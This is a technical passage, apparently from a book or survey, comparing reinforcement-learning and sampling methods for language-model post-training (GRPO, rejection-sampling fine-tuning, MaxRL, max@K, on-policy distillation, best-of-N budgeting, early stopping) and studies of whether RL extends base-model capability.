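With a pass-or-fail verifier, many of these methods increase some function of p, the policy's pass rate on a prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which function each method increases. The average update for a prompt is a weight multiplied by the gradient of p, the direction in which p rises fastest:

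| Method | Weight | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce with rewards of 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Average over the passing responses of eight | (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| The same average, unlimited draws | 1/p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) has a weight of 1 if the developer pools all passing responses, because easy prompts then supply more examples. If the developer instead averages over each prompt's passing responses, every solved prompt counts equally, so hard prompts have more influence than they do under pooling. Both results assume that the responses are newly sampled from the current policy.

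*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the average over passing responses into a training method called MaxRL. MaxRL divides (reward − group mean) by the group mean instead of the standard deviation, so when two of eight responses pass, each pass has a weight of 3 and each failure has a weight of −1. Drawing more responses per prompt moves MaxRL's objective towards the one in the last row of the table, whereas in Reinforce it only reduces noise.

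MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with two Qwen3 models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When sampling repeatedly with a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. On a small, fixed set of school problems, GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes.

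Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. All of them reach their maximum when the policy solves every prompt every time, so a policy flexible enough to do that would end up equally good whichever one it was trained on. The MaxRL results suggest that the choice matters in practice, when training stops well short of that point.

### One hundred counting problems

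Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger advantage for GRPO over RFT. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on generated problems, such as taking the integers from 3 to 51, keeping the multiples of 8, squaring them, reversing their digits and finding the median. For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 responses per prompt from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO drew eight responses at a time from the current policy over 300 steps. RFT used the best of nine settings for each prompt set, 27 runs in all, while GRPO used one existing recipe without tuning.

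The comparison covered 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the untrained model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems at temperature 0, averaged over three runs. The untrained model scored 67.3 per cent.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) | Equal number of draws | Registered in advance |
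|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | Yes | No |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | Yes | No |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | No (14,016 against 19,200) | Yes |

None of the three pairs was both registered in advance and matched on the number of draws, but GRPO's lead was similar in all three, so the extra draws are unlikely to explain the largest lead. Responses that reached a length limit counted as wrong, and GRPO's reached it more often. Even if every truncated RFT response had been right and every truncated GRPO response wrong, GRPO would have led by at least 6 points. On a separate set of harder problems, so many GRPO responses reached the limit that Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

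RFT's training data included relatively few responses to hard problems. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses kept for training, or 7.5 per cent. On the hard third of the test problems, the untrained model scored 29 per cent, the RFT models 23 to 30 per cent, and the GRPO models 41 to 58 per cent.

Chaudhry predicted that restricting RFT to the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, because GRPO also learns nothing from uniform groups. Instead, the curated RFT models scored 2.7 points below the mixed ones. The filter left the imbalance in place, since easy prompts still supplied more correct responses. It also removed 20 hard prompts and only 7 easy ones. GRPO scored about the same with or without curation. On the mixed prompts, the share of its groups that were uniform rose from 26–29 per cent at the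 start of training to 61–70 per cent at the end.

Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, drawing new responses from the latest model after each round. This raised accuracy by 3.2 points, about 30 per cent of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The estimate is rough because the repeated version also took more training steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

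### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies tested different versions of RFT. Xiong and colleagues ran RAFT with a huge pool of prompts and drew new responses from the current policy at every iteration. The main version in Chaudhry's experiment reused one set of responses from the untrained model, on at most 100 prompts. Such a set becomes stale as the policy improves, because it contains few solutions to the hard problems that the policy has only begun to solve. Drawing fresh responses for three rounds helped, but GRPO did so for 300 rounds.

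Neither tuning nor the measure of accuracy explains the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, while Chaudhry tuned only the one that performed worse. Xiong and colleagues scored responses sampled at temperature 1, and by that measure Chaudhry's single-round RFT did improve the model, from 42.5 per cent to between 51 and 54, but GRPO still reached 70 to 77 per cent. Rewarding the model for stating any final answer, correct or not, raised accuracy to 60 per cent, so gains in sampled accuracy can overstate what a model has learned about solving problems.

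Neither study isolates the value of failed responses. In the counting experiment, GRPO also had fresher samples than RFT and a higher learning rate on the curated prompts. A fairer test would give RFT new responses at every step and the same number of examples from each prompt. Both studies used models of at most 7 billion parameters and verifiers on problems with exact answers. Their results may not carry over to training for helpfulness or honesty with a reward model, where there is often no clear line between a failed response and an ordinary one.

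### Training for the best of K draws

GRPO raises the average reward of single responses. If a system will draw K responses and return the best one, the developer can train for the expected reward of that best response instead. This objective is called max@K, and with a pass-or-fail verifier it is the same as pass@K.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, derive a weight for each response from the groups of K that can be formed from the draws:

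weight of response i = average best reward in groups containing i − average best reward in groups without i

The next table applies this formula to the eight responses about the costly mistake. The GRPO weights are on a different scale, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Response | Reward | GRPO | max@2 | max@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
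| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.39 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −0.49 | −0.21 |

As K grows, the update concentrates on response 4. At K = 4, the bottom four responses have the same weight, so response 6, which advises saying nothing about the mistake, is pushed down no more than the mediocre response 3. This weighting is reasonable if a reliable scorer will pick among the responses, but a poor choice for an assistant that answers once.

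With a verifier, max@K training gives a prompt the weight K(1 − p)^(K−1), where p is the probability that the policy solves it. At K = 8, the weight is 5.6 when p is 5 per cent and 0.06 when p is 50 per cent, so nearly all the training effort goes to hard prompts.

An earlier method, PKPO, weights each response by how much it improves, on average, on the best of K − 1 others. This weight is never negative, and at K = 2 even response 2, which ranks seventh of eight, would get 0.16. The update is still correct on average, but noisier than with weights that sum to zero. Takashiro and colleagues used such weights and cut an estimate of the noise by 77 per cent on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4 per cent on that model and by 5.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

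### Scoring every token with a teacher

GRPO gives a response one weight however long it is. In on-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores the student's own response, every token gets its own weight. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for a token as

token reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher gave it 20 per cent, the token's reward is −1.1. If the student gave it 10 per cent and the teacher 50 per cent, the reward is 1.6. Because each token has its own reward, the student can learn which steps of a long answer to change. One response per prompt is enough, and the student can still learn from prompts it always fails.

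The method requires the teacher to supply probabilities for text that the student wrote, so finished answers from the teacher are not enough. The standard form also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, a restriction that *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) tries to remove. A full comparison needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but most implementations score only the token that the student drew. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) instead compares the student's 16 most likely tokens.

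*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which each prompt goes to the teacher that specialises in its subject. Lambert traces this approach to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi.

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the token reward measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. On average it is highest when the student copies the teacher exactly, so the student is rewarded for copying the teacher's errors too. The teacher's guidance also becomes less reliable further into the student's response, according to *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026). As one remedy, *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each token the teacher suggests by how much it would raise the student's expected reward.

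*On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) has the teacher, as well as the student, answer the prompt several times. It keeps a correct teacher answer, choosing the one closest to the student's own response if there are several. If all the teacher's answers are wrong, it uses the known solution. The student then learns from both this correct response and the teacher's scores on the student's own text.

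## Choosing N and spending the sampling budget

Fine-tuning on the best response, building a preference pair and running GRPO all start from a batch of scored responses, but their costs are distributed differently. For P prompts with N responses each, the total is roughly

cost = P × ( N × (g + s) + m × t )

where g is the cost of generating one response, s the cost of scoring it and t the cost of training on it. The developer trains on m responses per prompt, which is 1 for RFT, 2 for DPO with a single pair and N for GRPO. Raising N from 8 to 64 makes generation and scoring eight times as expensive in all three cases, but only in GRPO does it also raise the cost of training.

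### How much compute goes to sampling

Reinforcement learning needs responses from the latest policy, so it must generate new ones after every update. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed training runs in which each update waits for all the responses to finish. Sampling took 49 per cent of the time with responses of ordinary length and 58 per cent with longer chains of reasoning. Earlier studies they cite report 70 to more than 90 per cent. Longer responses take more time because the model generates one token at a time, and a few very long ones can leave most of the processors idle.

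Reinforcement learning has also grown relative to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert reports that it took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026. If sampling accounted for half of Beam's reinforcement learning, it used nearly a third of the GPU-hours of the two stages combined, and at 90 per cent it used more than half. Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, takes 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. That estimate covers scoring and training as well as sampling.

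With small models and short answers, training can be harder to scale than sampling. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Generating 512 responses at once instead of 8 cut the sampling time per token by a factor of 21, but policy updates ran out of memory above 32 responses per GPU.

### Many candidates or many prompts

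A budget of 32,768 responses is enough for 16 responses to each of 2,048 prompts or two responses to each of 16,384. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two averages only 0.56. The larger N gives better examples but covers an eighth as many prompts.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used a large N to replace human labels in reward model training. They first trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they drew 64 responses from the policy, ran a tournament with the preference model to find the best and worst, and added that pair to the training data for a new reward model. They filtered out pairs on which the preference model had low confidence and responses that had low probability under the policy.

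The new pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3 per cent, a gain similar to or larger than that from adding the human labels for the other half. The pairs also had the advantage of coming from the policy whose responses the reward model would later score.

Pace and colleagues prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, the label on such a pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 80 per cent. The assumption is strong because it rules out large errors on rare responses, which are more likely to turn up when N is large.

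### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied how the choice of N affects what a reward model learns. Their simplest case pairs the best of N draws with a separate random draw. If every response is rare and none tie, a reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind learns

reward = (N − 1) × log F + constant

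where F is again the share of draws that score no higher. The learned rewards rank all responses correctly, whatever the value of N. What changes is the margin, the difference in learned reward between two responses. Between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, it is 0.59 at N = 2 and 8.8 at N = 16. With limited data, the reward model's estimates contain errors, and a wide margin makes it less likely that an error will reverse the order of two responses.

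A larger N narrows the range of comparisons. If a pair includes the best of the N draws, both responses can be below the median only when all N draws are, which happens for a quarter of pairs at N = 2 and one pair in 65,536 at N = 16. A reward model trained on the N = 16 pairs therefore gets almost no direct evidence about which of two poor responses is worse.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this range with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low if two reward models could agree closely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Their bound on the reward model's accuracy contains an error term proportional to

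C(n) / (N² × connectivity)

where C(n) shrinks as the number of pairs n grows. A larger N widens margins, which reduces the error through N², but it can also lower connectivity, which increases the error. They describe the loss of connectivity as exponential in N, though their upper limit on connectivity includes a term that does not shrink with N. If the rejected response is a random draw, the data still contain comparisons between top responses and all the others. The loss is more severe for best-against-worst pairs, which at very large N compare only the two extremes.

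To test the theory, they generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ranked them with an existing reward model, Skywork. They then trained a new reward model on the resulting pairs and measured how often it agreed with Skywork on test pairs. Two of the datasets gave the same accuracy:

| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
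| Labels, if one pick of the best counts as one label | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Labels, if each two-way comparison counts as one | 30,720 | 8,192 |
| Expected pairs with both responses below the median | 0.03 | 2,048 |

The N = 2 dataset needed four times as many pairs but half as many responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise using a larger N when labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more pairs when generation is the bottleneck.

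The advice for scarce labels depends on what counts as a label. Pukdee and colleagues count one pick from N responses as one label, and suggest that a tournament could find the best response with about log₂ N comparisons. But log₂ N is the number of rounds, and a tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons over its four rounds. If labellers compare responses two at a time, the N = 16 dataset needs almost four times as many judgments as the N = 2 dataset, and the advantage of a large N disappears. Their example of an easy pick is choosing the best of several images, which people can do at a glance, but choosing the best of 16 long answers is much more work.

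On UltraFeedback, small N caught up with large N as the number of pairs grew but did not overtake it. On synthetic data with only 16 possible responses, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N from 8,192 pairs upwards. At 131,072 pairs, its accuracy was up to 10 per cent higher than that of N = 8. The synthetic test weighted all pairs of responses equally, so gaps in the training comparisons reduced accuracy more. Pukdee and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the difference. Neither test included labelling noise or used the reward model to train a policy.

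### Choosing what to sample from

A developer can also widen the margin between two particular responses by changing which responses the model tends to produce, because the margin depends on how many draws rank between them. Suppose an acceptable response is at the 60th percentile and a harmful one is at the 40th. At N = 4, the margin is 3 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 1.2. If the developer adds middling responses until the two are at the 70th and 30th percentiles, the margin rises to about 2.5.

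For safety data, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many responses that are flawed but not dangerous. For reasoning, they recommend using a model that often produces nearly correct solutions, and for general instructions, they recommend sampling a broad range of middling to good responses.

They tested this with 512 pairs per dataset and N = 4, making responses in a chosen score range more or less common. On a safety dataset, adding responses from the bottom 30 per cent improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. On school mathematics, removing middling responses helped and adding high-scoring ones hurt. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell when they added responses with middling to high scores and rose when they removed them.

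Pukdee and colleagues attribute the mathematics result, which does not obviously follow from the advice to sample nearly correct solutions, to the model's strength. Its typical response already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test pairs, so the useful additions were lower-scoring responses. To apply the principle, a developer therefore has to know which scores matter for the important comparisons. Adding responses from one score band in these experiments also took about nine draws for every four kept, and it required a scorer before the new reward model existed.

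### Stopping when another draw is unlikely to pay

With a fixed N, prompts whose responses are all alike get as many draws as prompts whose responses vary widely. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead decide after each draw whether to continue, aiming to maximise the reward of the best response minus a fixed penalty c for every draw.

The rule is simple if the distribution of rewards is known. For normally distributed rewards, the expected improvement from one more draw is

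gain = σ × ( φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)) )

The rewards have standard deviation σ, and the best reward so far is z standard deviations above the mean. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Sampling should stop once the gain falls below c.

For the question about a costly mistake, the mean reward was 0.4 and the standard deviation was about 1.0. After three draws the best reward was 1.2, so a fourth draw had an expected gain of 0.12 and was worth making because this exceeded c = 0.1. The fourth draw scored 2.1, which left a fifth draw with an expected gain of only 0.02. The developer would therefore stop after four draws, having already found the best of the eight responses.

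The mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a new prompt are unknown in practice, so BEACON makes three draws, estimates both from their rewards, and updates the estimates after each further draw. The value of continuing also depends on the uncertainty in these estimates and the number of draws still allowed, so BEACON looks up the stopping threshold in a precomputed table. It stops early when rewards barely vary or when one response scores far above the rest.

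Wan and colleagues compared BEACON at c = 0.1 with a fixed 32 draws. The table shows accuracy on 120 competition math problems and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the same reward model throughout.

| Model | Test | Fixed 32 draws | BEACON | BEACON's average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
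| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | Mathematics | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Grok-3-Mini | AlpacaEval 2 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

BEACON made 51 to 88 per cent fewer draws and scored slightly lower in every row. A smaller fixed N would also save many of these draws, because the last of the 32 add little. In a fairer test that gave both methods the same average number of draws, BEACON reached higher accuracy and reward.

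The method assumes that rewards are roughly normal and that the reward model is accurate. It also has to wait for each score before deciding on the next draw. Drawing in batches of eight made it 2.85 times as fast but raised the average number of draws from 15.8 to 19.4. The delay matters less for training data because a developer can process many prompts at once.

Wan and colleagues also used BEACON to build preference pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with seven rounds of DPO on competition mathematics problems. One version drew 16 responses per prompt, and the other used BEACON to stop after between 3 and 16. Both paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The two versions had comparable accuracy, and BEACON's average number of draws fell from round to round as the policy's responses became more consistent.

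However, the two versions scored responses differently. The fixed version ranked responses by the reward model alone. The BEACON version adjusted each score according to whether the final answer was correct, for example doubling a positive score for a correct answer and halving it for a wrong one. Access to the correct answers may have made up for any loss from drawing fewer responses, so the experiment, which Wan and colleagues call preliminary, does not establish how much sampling BEACON can save in DPO.

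### Abandoning weak responses early

Unlike early stopping, which reduces the number of responses, speculative rejection reduces the average length of the rejected ones. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts far more responses than the GPU has memory to finish, sometimes thousands. When memory runs low, a reward model scores the unfinished responses and the program drops a fixed fraction of them, such as the lower-scoring half. The rest continue until memory runs low again. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring finished response.

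With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that ordinary best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. The benefit was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of the model because its responses were shorter, so rejecting them early saved less computation. Part of the advantage may come from software, since Sun and colleagues built an efficient sampling system for their method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function.

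The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, scores after 256 tokens correlated well with the final scores, and dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85.5 per cent of the tokens. Nobody can set that threshold in advance, because it requires knowing which response will win. Reward models are trained on complete responses, so they may misjudge a partial response that starts slowly but would end well.

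Sun and colleagues tested the method for answering requests, not for producing training data. It would fit RFT, which needs only the best response. It suits best-worst pairs and GRPO less well, because both also use poor responses, most of which would be unfinished.

ESPO, a reinforcement learning method from Gholipour and colleagues, trains on unfinished responses. It stops a response when the policy's token probabilities suggest that the response is going wrong, and treats it as a failure. This cut the number of generated tokens by more than 20 per cent and improved accuracy. On a competition mathematics test, ESPO scored 46.3 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for stopping the same share of responses at random, so the choice of which responses to stop mattered. The approach is riskier for tasks such as operating software, where the outcome may depend on the last step.

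### Generating many and training on a few

When training is the bottleneck, a developer can generate a large group of responses and train on only some of them. Xu and colleagues keep the m responses whose rewards have the greatest variance, and prove that these are always some of the highest-scoring responses and some of the lowest. From the eight responses about the costly mistake, this method keeps the four with rewards of 2.1, 1.2, −0.4 and −1.5. GRPO then calculates its weights from those four alone.

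When a verifier grades the responses, the rule keeps equal numbers of passes and failures where possible. If 2 of 64 responses pass and the developer keeps 16, the 16 include both passes, which then make up 12.5 per cent of the training data instead of 3 per cent.

Across six set-ups with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues' method reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast, though without generating fewer responses per prompt. In the four single-GPU set-ups, it generated two to eight times as many as ordinary GRPO. In the other two, both methods generated 512 per prompt, but Xu and colleagues' method trained on only 128 of them.

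The gain therefore depends on updates taking a long time relative to sampling. If sampling takes 90 per cent of each step, training on a quarter of the responses can shorten the step by at most 7.5 per cent. On school mathematics, generating around 64 responses per group worked best, and results got worse beyond 128, partly because generation slowed down.

Keeping only the highest-scoring responses did worse than keeping both the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which is consistent with the evidence that failed responses help GRPO. *GRPODropout* (2026) also reports that removing some of a group's responses can improve performance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling fewer responses for more prompts might produce similar gains, which is the original choice between a larger N and a larger P.

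### Dividing the budget by difficulty

The number of responses can also vary from prompt to prompt. DAPO discards groups whose responses all pass or all fail, since GRPO learns nothing from them, but it has to generate them first. Newer methods try to predict such groups and spend the draws elsewhere. Gholipour and colleagues survey many such methods, including these three:

| Method | How it estimates difficulty | Reported reduction in responses |
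|---|---|---|
| GRESO | The prompt's rewards earlier in training | Up to 70%, with no loss of quality |
| VIGOR | A few trial draws from the current policy | 57%, to reach a set quality in mathematics |
| KGPS | A statistical model of how pass rates change during training | 83%, compared with DAPO's method |

GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. VIGOR gives more draws to prompts whose trial rewards vary most. A fourth method, VIP, predicts each prompt's pass rate and then divides the draws to minimize noise in the policy update.

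A standard rule from survey statistics can be used to divide draws among prompts. The combined estimate of several averages is most precise when the number of draws from each source is proportional to that source's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a prompt with pass rate p. If 16 draws are split between a prompt that the policy solves half the time and one that it solves 5 per cent of the time, the first should get about 11 draws and the second about 5.

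All these methods depend on difficulty estimates staying accurate long enough to be useful, although pass rates change as the policy learns. Skipping prompts permanently also changes what the policy trains on. The reported savings are hard to compare because the baselines differ. They also can't be multiplied to get a combined saving, because two methods that remove the same waste save less together than their separate figures suggest, as Gholipour and colleagues point out.

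A split of the sampling budget that suits GRPO can be wrong for RFT, which needs at least one correct response per prompt and gains little from incorrect ones. Finding a correct response takes two draws on average at a pass rate of 50 per cent and 20 draws at 5 per cent. RFT should therefore give the harder prompt ten times as many draws as the easier one, whereas the rule for GRPO gives it fewer than half as many. At a pass rate of one in a million, even a thousand draws would find a correct response only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

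## What independent sampling cannot find

A developer can move draws from easy prompts to hard ones, but some responses are so rare that no practical number of draws is likely to produce one. Best-of-N can only choose among responses the policy has already produced, and training methods that use the same draws have the same limit.

### How many draws a rare response takes

If one draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent draws include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance reaches 95 per cent when N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, that is about 3/p draws, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

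| Success rate of one draw | Chance of a success in 16 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 14 |
| 2% | 28% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | about 3 million |

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a failed search. If all N samples fail, success rates up to about 3/N remain plausible at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is about 0.3 per cent after 1,024 failures and 31 per cent after eight.

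Selection cannot help when every sampled response fails. If a verifier scores the responses, the model learns nothing from that prompt under RFT, DPO or GRPO. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a key limitation of GRPO and similar algorithms, since the model cannot learn from a problem it fails hundreds of times in a row. A reward model makes the failure harder to notice, because one response always scores highest. If all eight responses to the question about the costly mistake had advised saying nothing, best-of-8 would still have put one of them into the training data.

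Independent draws can still repeat the same mistake. Suppose a policy takes the same dead-end approach to a maths problem 90 per cent of the time, and its other approaches succeed one time in five. Its overall success rate is 2 per cent, so it needs 149 draws for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and about 134 of those draws repeat the dead end. A sampler that could avoid that approach would need only 14 draws. Independent sampling cannot avoid it, because the outcome of one draw has no effect on the next.

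### When the base model overtakes the trained one

These limits hold for a fixed model. Reinforcement learning updates the model between batches, so it could in principle make a rare response common, then build on it to reach responses the original model would never have produced. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some hold that training on a model's own samples only makes the model reliable at what it could already do, while others have evidence that it can add abilities.

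Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for the sceptical view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They measured the pass@k of base models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them at large k. According to Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), this happened once k reached the hundreds, and the trained models solved almost no problems that their base models could not. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 draws per problem, only 0 to 1 per cent of the problems were solved by the trained model but not by its base model.

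*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports a similar crossing for a model trained with GRPO. The table shows pass@k on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Draws per problem | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 75.5% | 84.4% |
| 32 | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.5% |

The two models have about the same coverage at 256 draws, with a gap of one problem, but they differ greatly in how many draws they need.

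The curves can cross when training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set on 5 per cent of draws, and training raises this to 90 per cent on half the problems but cuts it to 0.1 per cent on the rest. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 5 to 45 per cent, yet the base model solves more of the problems when each model gets 14 or more draws per problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar pattern, which it calls "winner-take-all", in which training reinforces correct solutions that the base model already finds likely and suppresses unlikely ones. The paper attributes this to on-policy sampling, where a solution that the policy rarely draws rarely earns reward.

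A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) warns about such accidental successes and recommends following Yue and colleagues, who checked some of the base models' successful responses for valid reasoning.

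Even with many tries, a base model does not always solve every prompt that its trained version can. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two versions of an image generator on 398 prompts, with up to 128 tries each. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and missed 3 that the base model solved. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20. Most of the other 10 described an unusual combination of colours and positions. Training therefore increased the number of prompts the generator could solve in 128 tries, but for at least half of these 20, the base model could already produce a correct image about once in several hundred tries.

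### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang compared 20 released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models, which all wrote out long chains of reasoning already. Yang split each change in single-attempt accuracy on mathematics and physics problems into three parts. The first, finishing, comes from changes in how often the model answers before the token limit. The second, reliability, comes from changes in how often its finished answers are right. The third, reach, is the gain on problems that the starting model leaves unsolved.

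A problem counts towards reach only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Eight failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem, so Yang also subtracts the reverse quantity, the base model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82 per cent of the change in accuracy. When the base models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from reliability.

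Yang then examined 121 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its base model got wrong eight times. With 56 more draws per problem, the base models solved 87 of them. In another 22 cases, the trained model's advantage disappeared when Yang generated new responses, and in 9 the difference was due to the form of the answer. Only 3 were real gains in physics, and a check of 23 further cases found 2 more.

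The low figure for reach depends partly on its definition. If the base model leaves even one of its eight attempts unfinished, Yang credits any gain on that problem to finishing or reliability. Counting such problems as unsolved would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, from about 0.1 to 6.7 points. But Yang found little new reasoning on these problems either. He used a language model to identify the step that decided each problem, and in 56 of 57 cases that step also appeared in the base model's responses.

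### Sending more draws to hard problems

Training on problems of mixed difficulty tends to help the easy ones most, a pattern known as a Matthew effect. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided competition mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each group. Rewards rose clearly only on the easier groups, even though the researchers had already removed problems that remained unsolved after training.

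A developer can try to solve hard problems by drawing more samples for each. Yang studied such problems by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on physics with a method related to GRPO. On 160 problems that the model had failed throughout the first 30 steps of training, the untrained model solved 24 per cent with 64 draws per problem, and the share was still rising at that point. Raising the length limit from about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens increased this to 44 per cent, so a developer can sometimes find more solutions by allowing longer responses instead of more draws. At 64 draws, the model solved 41 per cent of the problems only with assistance, such as a question pointing to the right physical set-up, and did not solve 34 per cent under any condition that Yang tried.

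Standard training in this experiment used 16 draws per problem at each visit. Yang also ran a version that repeatedly revisited 60 hard problems, with 64 draws each time. The success rate on those problems rose from 10 to 28 per cent, but the model did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set.

The model had already solved each of the 60 problems at least once in 32 draws. At a success rate of 10 per cent, 64 draws almost always include a success, so the experiment shows what happens once sampling finds a solution. It does not test whether extra draws can find much rarer solutions.

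The finding that improvement did not spread to other problems is also uncertain. Yang wrote an easier version of each hard training problem, with the same physics in a new setting. Scores rose by 9.6 points more on the easier versions of problems where the model had earned reward late in training than on the other easier versions. After adjustments for differences between the problems, the gap was no longer clearly above zero. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, and Yang does not rule out some transfer.

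Nguyen and colleagues found signs of transfer in longer training. They measured pass@128 on three test sets after 512 steps of GRPO:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
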